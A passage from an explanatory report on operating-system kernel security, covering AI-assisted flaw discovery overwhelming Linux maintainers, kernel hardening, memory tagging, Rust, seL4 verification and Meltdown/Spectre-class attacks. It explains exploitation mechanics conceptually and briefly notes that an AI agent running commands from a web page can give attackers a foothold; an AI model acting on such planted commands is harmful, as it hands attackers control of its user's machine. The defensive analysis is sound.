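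The cautious policy explains why the counts are high, but not why they tripled, since it was already in force when Linux 6.9 came out. Tom's Hardware attributes the increase mainly to people searching old code with AI tools rather than to a decline in the kernel's quality. The count mostly reflects how hard people are looking, so a low count in earlier years did not mean that the kernel had few flaws.

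### Maintainers under load

Every report takes up some of a maintainer's time, even if it is wrong. According to TechSpot, kernel maintainers said they were getting five to ten security reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Some of the reports and patches describe problems that AI tools have made up.

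This has affected ordinary work on the networking code. For Linux 7.3, its maintainers accepted 648 patches into the branch for future development. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* reports that Jakub Kicinski, one of the maintainers, estimated that a third to a half of them were low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. The maintainers were using several AI models to help review patches, but found their help limited. In October they put off more than 50 less urgent fixes until the next release, according to Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel*.

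OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) argues that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have set up a program to send maintainers expert-checked findings together with patches, which OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) presents as a way to reduce the burden on maintainers. The program may help with false reports, but a maintainer still has to understand each patch before accepting it, and a careless fix can introduce a new flaw. The maintainers have also removed some code, including old drivers and the entire subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone standard, which eliminates every flaw in that code and prevents future ones.

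When Torvalds released a test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November, he passed on a hopeful claim from Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that checks and runs small programs loaded from user space. Starovoitov said that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Some news coverage gave the remark a wider meaning. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes it without mentioning that it concerned only BPF. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* makes clear that Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, though he gave no figures.

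BPF may also be an unusual case. Developers had used AI to review its new patches for some time, and many of its fixes come with a test that catches the bug if it returns. Whether the rest of the kernel can catch up depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows. A falling number of reports could mean that few are left, or only that current models can't find the others. The jump from 166 exploits to 948 is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Developers also keep adding code, and Linux 7.3 alone contained 18,765 changes.

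### Is an ordinary account as good as root?

Based on its results, OpenAI recommends, for the near and medium term, treating a low-privileged account on a system without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker.

For an unpatched system, this is a reasonable assumption even if the October figures are too high. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and models can already turn such information into exploits. Sometimes attackers don't need a model. Maintainers released the fix for OVSwrap on 24 July 2026, and a working exploit was public four days later. A system updated once a month could easily have been exposed for weeks.

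The claim may be too mild for up-to-date systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the latest kernel, and OpenAI says hundreds of the flaws they exploited were unknown to anyone else. Installing every available patch would not have stopped someone who had those exploits. The main protection against such attacks is that few people have access to a model this capable. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, but some security specialists expect openly available models to be as good at finding flaws soon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026).

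"Equivalent" is still too strong as a description of every attack. Root access works every time, whereas an exploit may fail on a different kernel version, crash the machine or alert whoever is monitoring it. The October targets were also stock desktop systems, which leave many kernel features open to ordinary users. A process that can reach less of the kernel can exploit fewer flaws. OpenAI itself recommends adding sandboxes and other layers of isolation.

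The claim also applies only to an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Kroah-Hartman's point about untrusted users applies here, because a server that runs only its owner's programs gives an attacker no account to start from unless one of those programs is compromised. On a laptop with a single owner, an AI agent that installs packages or runs commands from a web page can give an attacker that starting point. Hostile commands would run in an ordinary process, which could become root through any exploitable flaw in the kernel code it can reach.

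## Limiting the damage of kernel flaws

Developers cannot count on finding every kernel flaw before an attacker does, so they also try to limit the damage a flaw can do. They can leave the faulty code in place and make it harder to exploit, or they can reduce the harm from mistakes by writing code in a safer language or moving it out of the kernel. They can also prove mathematically that a kernel meets its specification, though so far this has worked only for very small kernels.

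### Making flaws harder to exploit

An attacker who can make the kernel write to the wrong place still has to turn that write into root access. SMEP and SMAP hinder this by keeping the kernel from straying into user memory. Four other protections are common:

| Protection | How it works | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) | The kernel starts at a different address each time the machine boots | Attacks that first learn an address, or need none |
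| Control-flow integrity (CFI) | The kernel checks that it jumps only to places its programmers intended | Attacks that change data without diverting the kernel's code |
| Hardened memory allocation | The kernel makes it hard to predict which records will share or reuse memory | Overflows inside one record, and attacks that can try many placements |
| Memory tagging | The processor compares a tag in each pointer with a tag on the memory | Accesses whose tags match, by luck or because the pointer is genuine |

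With KASLR, Linux on x86-64 places its code at a multiple of 2 MB within a 1 GB region, so there are at most 512 positions. A wrong guess usually crashes the machine. However, the code moves as a single block. Suppose a function always lies 0x1000 bytes after the start of the kernel, and a leak reveals that it is now at 0xffffffff9a401000. The kernel must then start at 0xffffffff9a400000, and the attacker can use a public copy of the same kernel to locate every other function.

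Control-flow integrity limits what an attacker can do by overwriting a stored code address. The kernel's record of an open file, for example, leads to the address of the function that reads that kind of file, and an attacker who overwrites this address can make the kernel run other code. SMEP stops the kernel from running code in user pages, so attackers usually string together fragments of the kernel's own code. With KCFI, a version used in Linux, the compiler places a number before each function, based on the types of the function's arguments and result. The kernel checks for the expected number before calling a function through a stored address, so an attacker can divert the call only to functions of the same type. Control-flow integrity does not protect data, so an attacker who can overwrite their own user ID can still change it from 1000 to 0, the ID of the root user.

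Hardened allocation makes it harder for an attacker to fill a freed slot with data of their choice. Linux can shuffle the order in which it hands out slots, or keep several pools of memory and pick between them at random. Apple's kernel groups records by type, so that a slot freed by one type is hard to fill with another. As Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains, this grouping works only in whole pages, which are 16 KB on iPhones. Small records in the same group share pages, so Apple uses memory tagging to protect them from one another.

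### Memory tagging step by step

Arm published its design for memory tagging in 2019 as a way to find bugs. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version and introduced it in September 2025 as part of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on the iPhone 17. It covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes.

In Arm's design, every 16 bytes of memory have a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. The tags take up one thirty-second as much space as the memory they describe. Each pointer also carries a tag in its top byte, which an Arm processor can ignore when it translates the address. Here is what happens to a 32-byte record:

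1. The allocator, the part of the kernel that hands out memory, chooses a tag for the record, say 5. It sets this tag on both 16-byte blocks and returns a pointer that also carries a 5.
2. Whenever the kernel uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags. They match, so the access goes ahead.
3. A bug makes the kernel write 40 bytes to the record. The last 8 would fall in the next record, to which the allocator gave a different tag, say 9. The processor raises a fault and blocks that part of the write.
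4. The kernel frees the record, and the allocator changes the tag to 12 before reusing the memory. If another part of the kernel still has the old pointer and uses it, the tags differ and the processor raises a fault.

The processor can also report mismatches late, which costs less time but gives an attacker a moment to act. Apple ruled this mode out.

The overflow in step 3 cannot succeed by luck, because the allocator gives neighbouring records different tags. If tags are otherwise random, a stray access to an unrelated record has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of finding a matching tag. An attack that needs two such accesses, to records with independent tags, succeeds on average once in 256 attempts, and one that needs *n* succeeds with probability (1/16)<sup>*n*</sup>.

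The chance that an old pointer to freed memory still matches the memory's tag depends on how often the allocator has reused the slot. Suppose the allocator always picks the new tag at random from the 15 other than the current one. The old pointer never matches after one change, and matches with probability 1/15 after two. If the chance of a match is *p*, it is (1 − *p*)/15 after the next change, which quickly settles near 1/16. A match is slightly more likely on systems that reserve some tags for special purposes.

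Eleven independent attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance. But a mismatch in the kernel normally crashes the machine, which leaves evidence and forces the attacker to start again. These crashes matter less to an attacker who targets a thousand machines at once, because about 62 of those attacks would get past a single check on the first attempt.

These odds hold only while the tags stay secret. Apple frequently reseeds the generator that picks them, and it designed its processors so that tags have no effect on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Researchers had used speculative execution to discover tags on Google's Pixel phones. Tagging also does not detect an overflow from one field of a record into another, because the whole record has the same tag. Apple considers such flaws extremely rare.

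None of the four kinds of protection would have stopped Copy Fail. Its exploit needed no kernel addresses, so random placement made no difference. The kernel ran its own encryption code in the normal way, so control-flow integrity had nothing to detect. The kernel had not freed anything too early, and its pointer to the cached page was valid, so it would have carried the right tag. The code should never have treated that page as writable, but the developers had never written this rule down.

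### How these protections have fared

In *SoK*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared 51 Linux protections with 121 public exploits released since 2015. They found that 31 of the protections could be bypassed by at least one exploit. The researchers call the other 20 effective, but only in the sense that none of the 121 exploits defeated them.

All 33 exploits that strung together fragments of kernel code could bypass KASLR, whereas only 4 of the 70 that diverted the kernel's code could bypass KCFI. This comparison probably overstates KCFI's effectiveness. KCFI arrived in Linux in 2022, and few desktop or server distributions have used it, so most of those exploits never had to bypass it.

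Another protection put a fixed number next to each process's credentials and checked that it had not changed. Since the number was always the same, an attacker who overwrote the credentials could write it back. All 12 exploits that overwrote credentials this way could get past the check, and Linux developers have removed it. A better protection can also fail if an attacker breaks something it depends on. For instance, KCFI works only while the kernel's code stays the same, and an attacker who can alter the page tables may be able to change that code.

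Hu and colleagues also found unsuitable settings in four of ten distributions. The thesis *kernel security in the wild* describes a similar problem on Android, where many devices remained vulnerable to known kernel attacks even though a protection or patch existed.

AI models can now get past some of these protections. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had gained root on Linux without human help by exploiting race conditions and bypassing KASLR. OpenAI's October exploits also got past a distribution's standard protections. The ten new techniques came from a sample of only 166 of those exploits, according to Help Net Security, so the rest may contain more.

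Memory tagging does not stop every exploit either. In 2026 the security company Calif announced what it believed was the first public kernel exploit for macOS on a machine with MIE. The exploit let an unprivileged user on a Mac with Apple's M5 processor become root using only normal system calls. One of the researchers found the two flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The AI model Mythos Preview helped to find the flaws and build the exploit, but Calif thought a model would struggle to get past MIE without human experts.

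MIE had done better in Apple's own tests. The company's attack team tried to adapt real exploit chains, which use several flaws in sequence, and could not rebuild any of them to work around MIE, even with new flaws swapped in. Both results can be right, because Apple designed MIE mainly against spyware that attackers have to get into somebody's phone, whereas Calif started with an account on the machine. Calif also withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the flaws, so outsiders could not tell whether the exploit defeated the tag checks or avoided triggering them. Still, Apple's stated aim was to make such attacks immensely more expensive, and six days of work by a small team costs little, even if the team is very good.

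### Writing kernel code in Rust

Memory tagging catches bad memory accesses as they happen, whereas the programming language Rust prevents many of them before the program runs. Nearly all of Linux is written in C, so programmers must keep track of which memory is still in use. In Rust, each piece of data has an owner, and the compiler adds code to free the data when the owner has finished with it. The compiler rejects programs that could use the data afterwards, or in which two threads could change the same data without coordination. These rules would normally have caught the logoff flaw in ksmbd, in which one thread freed a record that another was using. Rust also checks array positions while the program runs, and stops the code before it can access memory outside the array.

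Linux has accepted Rust code since version 6.1, released in December 2022, and its maintainers agreed in December 2025 that Rust was no longer experimental in the kernel. Hu and colleagues had left Rust out of their comparison because few real systems used it.

The rules have a large exception, because kernel code has to handle raw addresses, control devices and call C functions, and the Rust compiler cannot check that this is safe. Programmers put such code in blocks marked `unsafe` and are responsible for checking it themselves. The first CVE for Rust code in Linux, also from December 2025, concerned an `unsafe` block in Binder, which carries messages between Android processes. The block removed an entry from a list on the mistaken assumption that no other thread could be changing it, and this could crash the machine. Rust code in the kernel also shares an address space with millions of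 lines of C, so a stray write by the C code can corrupt the Rust code's data.

Rust does not stop a programmer from forgetting a permission check. It could have prevented Copy Fail if the programmers had given read-only pages their own type, because the compiler could then have rejected the encryption code's writes to them. If all pages had shared a single type, the flawed code would have compiled.

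### Moving code out of the kernel

A driver written in Rust still runs in kernel mode. A microkernel runs only the essentials in kernel mode, such as switching between processes and managing page tables. Drivers, file systems and network code run as processes. To read a file, a program sends a message through the microkernel to a file server, which may then send one to a disk driver. Each of these processes has its own address space and should have only the rights it needs, so taking over the sound driver does not give an attacker access to the disk.

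Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much this would help. They took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical in the CVE catalogue as of late 2017, and imagined a system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines. They then asked what each flaw could do there to a security-critical program that had no bugs of its own and used the network, stored files and the display. Two of the authors judged every flaw separately, assuming its worst possible effect, and the third settled any disagreement. Three flaws had too little information to judge. The results for the other 112 were:

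| Effect of the redesign | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A microkernel removes the threat | 33 | 29% |
| A microkernel removes it only if its developers have proved it correct | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only make a service unavailable | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter data in a service | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A malicious packet could make the driver copy too much data and overwrite kernel memory. If the driver had run as a process, it could have damaged only its own memory. The redesign would not have helped with a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, because that driver needed a connection that an attacker could also use to replace the phone's start-up software and so run code before any kernel had started.

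Heiser and his colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter data in a service the program uses, perhaps its files. They also assume a program that trusts these services as little as possible, for instance by encrypting what it stores, and they accept that most existing programs do not work this way. Some of the judgements were close. The text describes one file-system flaw as a threat only to availability, but the results table lists it as a threat to secrecy and integrity too. Heiser is also one of seL4's creators. The share of flaws that would disappear entirely, 40%, is a sounder measure of the benefit, and the researchers put its statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

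The sample included only critical flaws, those scoring at least 9.0, so it would have excluded Copy Fail, which scored 7.8. On a microkernel, the encryption code involved would probably have run as a separate process. If the file server had shared the cached page with that process as read-only, the page tables would have blocked the write. But the file server must be able to write to its own cached copies, so nothing would block a similar mistake in its own code.

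Microkernels have a reputation for being slow. An ordinary system call enters and leaves kernel mode once, while a request to a server does so twice and also switches address space twice. In the 1980s this made microkernels perform badly, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one such system. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, calculates the present overhead for a busy machine that makes 61,000 system calls a second. If each call needs two round trips between processes, at 1,000 processor cycles each, switching takes 122 million cycles a second, or about 1% of the capacity of a four-core processor running at 3 GHz. If the processor was 25% busy under Linux, this switching would increase its work by 4%. The calculation leaves out copying data between servers.

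### The CrowdStrike outage

Windows has a much larger kernel, and outside companies add their own code to it. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs as a driver in the kernel, where it can see events early and is harder for an intruder to switch off.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new detection rules. One rule made the driver look for a 21st input value when the rest of the program supplied only 20. The driver read past the end of the list, the processor raised a fault, and Windows stopped the whole machine, as it does when it cannot safely recover from a failure in kernel code. Because the driver started early in the boot process, many machines crashed again each time they restarted, until somebody removed the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million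 Windows machines.

No attacker was involved, and the boundary between user space and kernel space worked as designed. It could not contain the driver's error because the driver ran in kernel space. If the same error had occurred in a user-space process, the kernel would have ended that process and kept the machine running. Writing the driver in Rust might not have prevented the crash, because a failed array bounds check in kernel code can also stop the machine unless the programmer has handled that case.

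In November 2024 Microsoft said it would let security products run outside the Windows kernel. The following June it announced a private preview, for a group of security companies, of the interfaces those products would use. macOS has had such interfaces since 2019.

Moving a security product out of the kernel makes its crashes less damaging but creates other problems. Malware with administrator rights may try to stop the product's process, so the kernel has to give that process special protection. If the kernel depends on the process to approve or deny an action and the process has crashed, the kernel must either allow the action unchecked or block it. The product also keeps much of its authority, so if it can quarantine any file, a bad rule can still make it quarantine one that Windows needs.

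### What the seL4 proofs establish

Microkernels are small enough for developers to attempt the verification that Anderson's panel wanted. seL4, now about 10,000 to 12,000 lines long, was the first kernel whose developers proved that its code implements its specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes several proofs that fit together:

- Everything the C code does is something the specification allows. This rules out overflows, crashes and other coding errors in the kernel.
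- The specification lets the kernel enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, so processes cannot read, alter or block what they have no right to.
- The machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

To make the specification enforceable, seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that refers to one object and records what its holder may do with that object, rather like a file descriptor. A process must present the right token with each request, which helps to prevent confused deputy attacks. Linux uses the same term for the separate powers into which it divides root privilege.

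The proofs do not cover the small amount of assembly code or the code that starts the kernel, and they assume that the hardware works as specified. An attacker who replaces the start-up software, as the touchscreen flaw allowed, can therefore defeat seL4 even though the proofs remain valid. The proofs also exclude timing side channels and machines that run seL4 on several processor cores at once, although work on the multicore case is under way. The unproved parts still need ordinary security work, and the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* describes an audit that strengthened them for version 17.0.0.

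The original proof that the 8,500 lines of C code were correct was 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. At 1,760 working hours a year, that is a little over two hours per line of C. According to microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, seL4 cost two to three times as much as a similar system with ordinary quality assurance. Heiser maintains in a later article that it cost no more than other software built to very high standards but without a proof.

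### Why mainstream kernels have not followed

Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Linux has about 4,700 times as many lines as the version of seL4 in the original proof. If its specification were larger in the same proportion, verifying all of Linux would take 4,700<sup>2</sup> × 11 person-years, or more than 240 million. Dividing the work into 4,700 independent modules would reduce this to about 52,000 person-years, but Heiser calls such a saving highly optimistic, and the parts of Linux are far from independent. Developers would also have to keep repairing the proof, since a single Linux release can contain over 18,000 changes.

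Replacing Linux with seL4 would be a huge task too, because seL4 has no file system, network code or device drivers. Developers have to write these as processes, which the kernel's proofs do not cover. Most of the successful seL4 projects so far have involved its creators or graduates of their university. Newer systems such as LionsOS supply many of the missing parts. The LionsOS driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine. However, it is meant for devices with a fixed purpose, and its verification should finish in 2027.

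seL4 is also used here, in electric cars made by NIO and in military drones. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to break into a drone that used seL4, and nobody succeeded. By Anderson's reasoning, the contest is weak evidence that seL4 is secure, and the proofs are much better evidence.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models could reduce the work of verification. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on steps from seL4's existing proofs. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. In an earlier test by other researchers, GPT-4 proved 27.06% of a different set of 340 seL4 theorems.

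seL4's developers use a program called Isabelle, which accepts a proof only if each step follows. A person therefore does not need to check every step of a model's proof, as they would with a model's bug report. But the model had an easier job than the people who first verified seL4, who had to work out which theorems they needed and how to divide the problem. The researchers gave the model the statement of each theorem, along with relevant definitions and results that people had already proved.

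More capable models have written much longer proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F\*, a programming language for verified software, says that since late 2025 AI agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. The claim is not about kernels, which must deal with interrupts, hardware and several cores at once.

Even if proofs took less work, they could rule out a logic error only if someone had thought of the rule it breaks and included that rule in the specification. If a specification did not forbid a process with read-only access to a file from changing the file's cached copy, a kernel with Copy Fail's mistake could still satisfy it.

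## When the hardware breaks its own rules

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as specified, which is premise 5 of the isolation argument. Some processors and memory chips have violated this assumption, so isolation can fail even when the kernel has no bugs. Some processors leak protected data because they use it in computations before they block access to it. Some memory chips change stored bits when a program repeatedly reads nearby data. A leak can give an attacker passwords and encryption keys, and a changed bit in the right place can give control of the whole machine.

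### How a processor works ahead

A value that is not in the processor's caches can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. To avoid sitting idle, a modern processor starts on later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting, a technique called out-of-order execution. Often, which instructions come next depends on a value that has not arrived. For example, a program might do one thing if x is less than 16 and another if it isn't. If x has not arrived, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened at that branch before, saves its registers and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, so the program gets the same answer either way.

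This clean-up does not extend to the caches, which hold copies of recently used data in blocks that are typically 64 bytes long. If an instruction on the wrong path loaded something, the copy stays in the cache. A process cannot inspect a cache directly, but it can time its own reads. In a technique called Flush+Reload, a process removes a block of shared memory from the cache, waits, and times a read of that block. A fast read means some program has used the block in the meantime.

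Researchers had for years used cache timing to steal encryption keys. But *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that people had assumed mistaken speculation didn't affect security, because the processor reverts its results.

### Meltdown

Kernels used to map nearly all their pages into every process's address space and rely on the user/supervisor bit to stop the process from reading them. Meltdown showed that on many processors a process could still infer the kernel data that this bit prevented it from reading directly.

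Suppose a process tries to read a kernel byte whose value is 83, and its next instruction uses that byte to choose which of 256 pages in the process's own memory to read. An affected processor can fetch the byte before acting on the permission check. When the first instruction is due to complete, the processor refuses the access, discards the byte and raises a page fault, but by then it may already have loaded data from page 83. No register contains the byte, but that data is still in the cache. The process can then time reads of its 256 pages, find the fast one and infer the byte.

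Lipp and colleagues, whose paper *Meltdown* (2018) described the flaw, first reported reading kernel memory at 503 KB a second. In later tests they reached 582 KB a second on an Intel Core i7-8700K, with an error rate as low as 0.003%. These rates applied to data already in the cache closest to the processor core. They read 12.4 KB a second from the slowest cache. On most systems they read less than 10 bytes a second from main memory, until two optimizations raised the rate to 3.2 KB a second.

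Linux maps all physical memory into the kernel's address space, so an attacking process could read other processes' data as well as the kernel's. At 3.2 KB a second, copying 16 GB would take about 58 days. An attacker would do better to look for something small, since a 4 KB page containing a password would take little more than a second to copy.

The flaw affected Intel processor designs since at least 2010. The researchers also reproduced it on Samsung's own cores in a Galaxy S7 phone, and Arm identified its Cortex-A75 as affected. They could not make it work on AMD processors or on the other Arm cores they tried. Those processors also ran the instructions after a forbidden access, but probably did not let them use the forbidden value.

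Linux, Windows 10 and Android all leaked, although their kernels had set the permission bits correctly. Whether premise 5 failed depends on what a processor manual guarantees. The manual describes the contents of registers and memory and the faults that a program receives, but it did not guarantee that the time a read takes would reveal nothing. An affected processor could therefore follow the manual and still leak. On this reading, premise 5 was true but too weak, and the isolation argument needs hardware whose timing does not reveal data that the page tables protect. Kocher and colleagues call for updated processor specifications that state what information an implementation may leak.

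### Kernel page-table isolation

KAISER, the defence against Meltdown, existed before the flaw became public. Gruss, Lipp and colleagues had designed it, as *KASLR is Dead* describes, to stop processes from working out where the kernel was in memory. A process could test whether the kernel had mapped an address by trying to read it twice and timing the second page fault. On the researchers' machine, this fault took 12,282 clock cycles if the address was mapped and 12,307 if it was not. With KAISER, it took 14,621 cycles in both cases.

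KAISER gives each process two sets of page tables. While the process runs, the processor uses a set that maps the process's own memory and only a few kernel pages. These pages hold what the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel, such as the interrupt table, the entry code and the stacks on which it saves registers. On entry, the kernel switches to the other set, which maps the whole kernel as well as the process's memory. If a process tries to read a kernel secret, the processor has no translation for the address and can't fetch the data. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that this stopped Meltdown from reading kernel memory, except for the small amount that has to stay mapped.

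The kernel has to switch page tables before most of its memory is reachable, and the code that does this cannot easily check whether an interrupt arrived during user code or kernel code. KAISER places the two first-level tables 4 KB apart, at addresses that differ only in bit 12. The kernel clears that bit in CR3 on entry and sets it again before returning to the process. Clearing the bit has no effect if the kernel was already running, so the entry code doesn't need to check which code was interrupted.

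The extra tables take up little memory: 8 KB per thread, 12 KB per process and 1 MB for the whole system. On a desktop computer with a then-recent Skylake processor, KAISER slowed three sets of benchmarks by 0.28% on average and by 0.68% at most.

The slowdown was larger on other machines. In *x86_64* (2017), a thread on the Linux mailing list, Richard Weinberger reported that compiling a kernel inside virtual machines took about 10% longer on an older Intel server processor. Gruss (2017) replied in the same thread that the figure of less than 1% held only for very recent processors.

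The slowdown also depends on the program, because it occurs when a process enters or leaves the kernel. If switching page tables added 100 nanoseconds to each system call, a program making 20,000 calls a second would lose 0.2% of its time, and one making a million would lose 10%. Hansen (2017), an Intel engineer, posted a Linux version in *KAISER* and warned that it slowed system calls and interrupts. His main addition was support for TLB labels, which let the processor keep its cached translations when it switched tables.

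Linux adopted the design as kernel page-table isolation, and Windows and macOS built their own versions. Newer processors that block Meltdown in hardware do not need it. Koschel, Giuffrida and colleagues showed that this isolation does not completely hide kernel addresses on processors with tagged TLBs.

Removing translations also cannot protect data already inside the processor. The store buffer holds values that programs have written but that have not yet reached the cache. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an unprivileged process could recover from this buffer data that the kernel had recently written. Because of leaks like this, Linux clears some internal buffers on affected processors before returning to a process.

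### Spectre: correct code on the wrong path

In Meltdown, the attacker's own instructions touch kernel memory. In Spectre, which became public at the same time, the kernel's instructions do it.

A system call might take a position in a list. Its handler checks that the position is within the list, reads the entry there, and uses the entry's value to look something up in a second table. The check is correct, and no other thread can change the position after it. But if previous calls have all passed valid positions, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. Given a position far beyond the end of the list, it may start reading before it has finished the check. The data it reads could be part of an encryption key, and the lookup in the second table leaves a cached block whose location depends on that data. The check then fails and the handler returns an error, but the attacker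 can still use timing to find out which block the handler accessed.

Page-table isolation does not prevent this, because the handler runs at level 0 with the kernel's full page tables, and the kernel is allowed to read its own memory. Spectre needs only memory that the victim could read normally, as Kocher and colleagues point out, so it works even on a processor that blocks Meltdown completely. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) likens the misled code to a confused deputy, the kind of program that Eve exploited in DemoOS. A large kernel is an especially useful deputy because it can read so much memory. One suitable sequence of instructions in an obscure driver may be enough to leak data unrelated to the driver.

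Programmers can protect individual checks. Linux has a function that uses arithmetic to force an out-of-range position to 0, which leaves no branch for the processor to mispredict. But somebody has to find each risky check and add the protection. Ordinary testing won't find these checks, because the program's results are correct with or without the protection.

#### Borrowed predictions

A second form of the attack, Spectre v2, exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program has calculated. Kernels use them constantly, for example to call the function that reads a particular kind of file. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps. If an attacker can influence that prediction, the kernel briefly runs the wrong fragment of its own code, which can leave traces of a secret in the cache.

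In 2018 an attacker could influence the kernel's branch predictions from an ordinary process. On the Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues examined, two branches could share a prediction if only the lowest 20 bits of their addresses matched. Branches 1 MB apart could therefore share one, even if one branch belonged to a process and the other to the kernel. The researchers demonstrated Spectre attacks on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

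Manufacturers responded with newer processors that are supposed to prevent a process from influencing branch predictions in the kernel. These processors also provide a barrier instruction that discards old predictions, which kernels can use when switching between processes that need protection from one another.

### How the separation failed in 2025

*Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich, describes a race condition in this separation. The predictor labels each prediction with its privilege level, but information about branches and privilege changes reaches it with a delay. If the processor enters the kernel while an update from a process is still on its way, the predictor can give that update the kernel's label. This lets a process plant predictions that the processor later uses for kernel code. Similar races broke the barrier instruction and the separation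 between virtual machines and the hypervisor.

The flaw affects all Intel processors since 2018, according to All About Industries' *Systemic Weakness CPU Security Vulnerabilities*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Razavi said it could let an attacker read the cache and working memory of another user of the same processor. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode, a low-level program inside the processor that the manufacturer can update. In *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel reports that the update changed standard benchmark results by no more than their normal variation.

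Wiebing and Giuffrida of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam asked whether a perfect separation would be enough. They show in *Training Solo* that it would not, because an attacker can get the kernel to train the predictor against itself. The training and the misprediction then both happen in kernel mode, so there is nothing for the separation to block. The researchers found three ways to do this:

- **Branch history.** Many processors base a prediction on the path of recent branches as well as on the current one. Linux lets processes supply small filters, for instance to restrict system calls, and the kernel runs them. An attacker can use such a filter to make the kernel follow a misleading path. This leaked kernel memory at 1.7 KB a second on Lunar Lake, Intel's newest design in the tests.
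- **Branch addresses.** Two kernel branches can share a prediction if their addresses are similar enough. Such collisions were scarce, but the researchers still found 898 code fragments that an attacker might be able to use.
- **Direct branches.** On some processors, a branch with a fixed destination can influence the prediction for an indirect branch. Intel calls one form of this flaw Indirect Target Selection. It leaked kernel memory at 17 KB a second on Intel's 10th- and 11th-generation processors.

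The attack's use of filters is a problem for defenders because filters are a standard part of many sandboxes. Linux had already stopped unprivileged users from running a more powerful kind of filter, partly because of Spectre, but the simple kind was enough for this attack.

The direct-branch flaws also broke the separation itself, because its designers had assumed that only indirect branches could train these predictions. The flaws brought back the original attacks between processes and between virtual machines. On 10th-generation Intel processors, the researchers could also read the hypervisor's memory from inside a virtual machine at 8.5 KB a second.

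According to the list quoted by GamingOnLinux (2025), the branch-history attack affects some Arm designs and every Intel processor with the newer form of separation. Indirect Target Selection affects 9th- to 11th-generation Core processors and second- and third-generation Xeons. The fixes included microcode, new instructions and changes to operating systems and hypervisors. None of the three attacks affected AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD's protection looks like Intel's on paper, but Wiebing and Giuffrida found that it stops all speculation past indirect branches in the kernel.

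AMD fared worse with VMScape, another attack from ETH Zurich, published in September 2025. It affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake, according to the abstract reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering. In this attack, a virtual machine influences predictions in QEMU, an ordinary process on the host computer that provides the virtual machine with its devices. Existing protections covered the host's kernel better than its processes. Linux now uses the barrier instruction when control passes from a virtual machine to such a process, which typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

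Some of the measured leak rates differ enormously:

| Attack | Processor | Memory read | Rate | Time to read 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Intel Core i7-8700K | Kernel | 582 KB/s | 1.7 seconds |
| Training Solo, direct branches | Intel 10th–11th generation | Kernel | 17 KB/s | 1 minute |
| Training Solo, direct branches | Intel 10th generation | Hypervisor | 8.5 KB/s | 2 minutes |
| Training Solo, branch history | Intel Lunar Lake | Kernel | 1.7 KB/s | 10 minutes |
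| VMScape | AMD Zen 4 | QEMU process on the host | 32 B/s | 8.7 hours |

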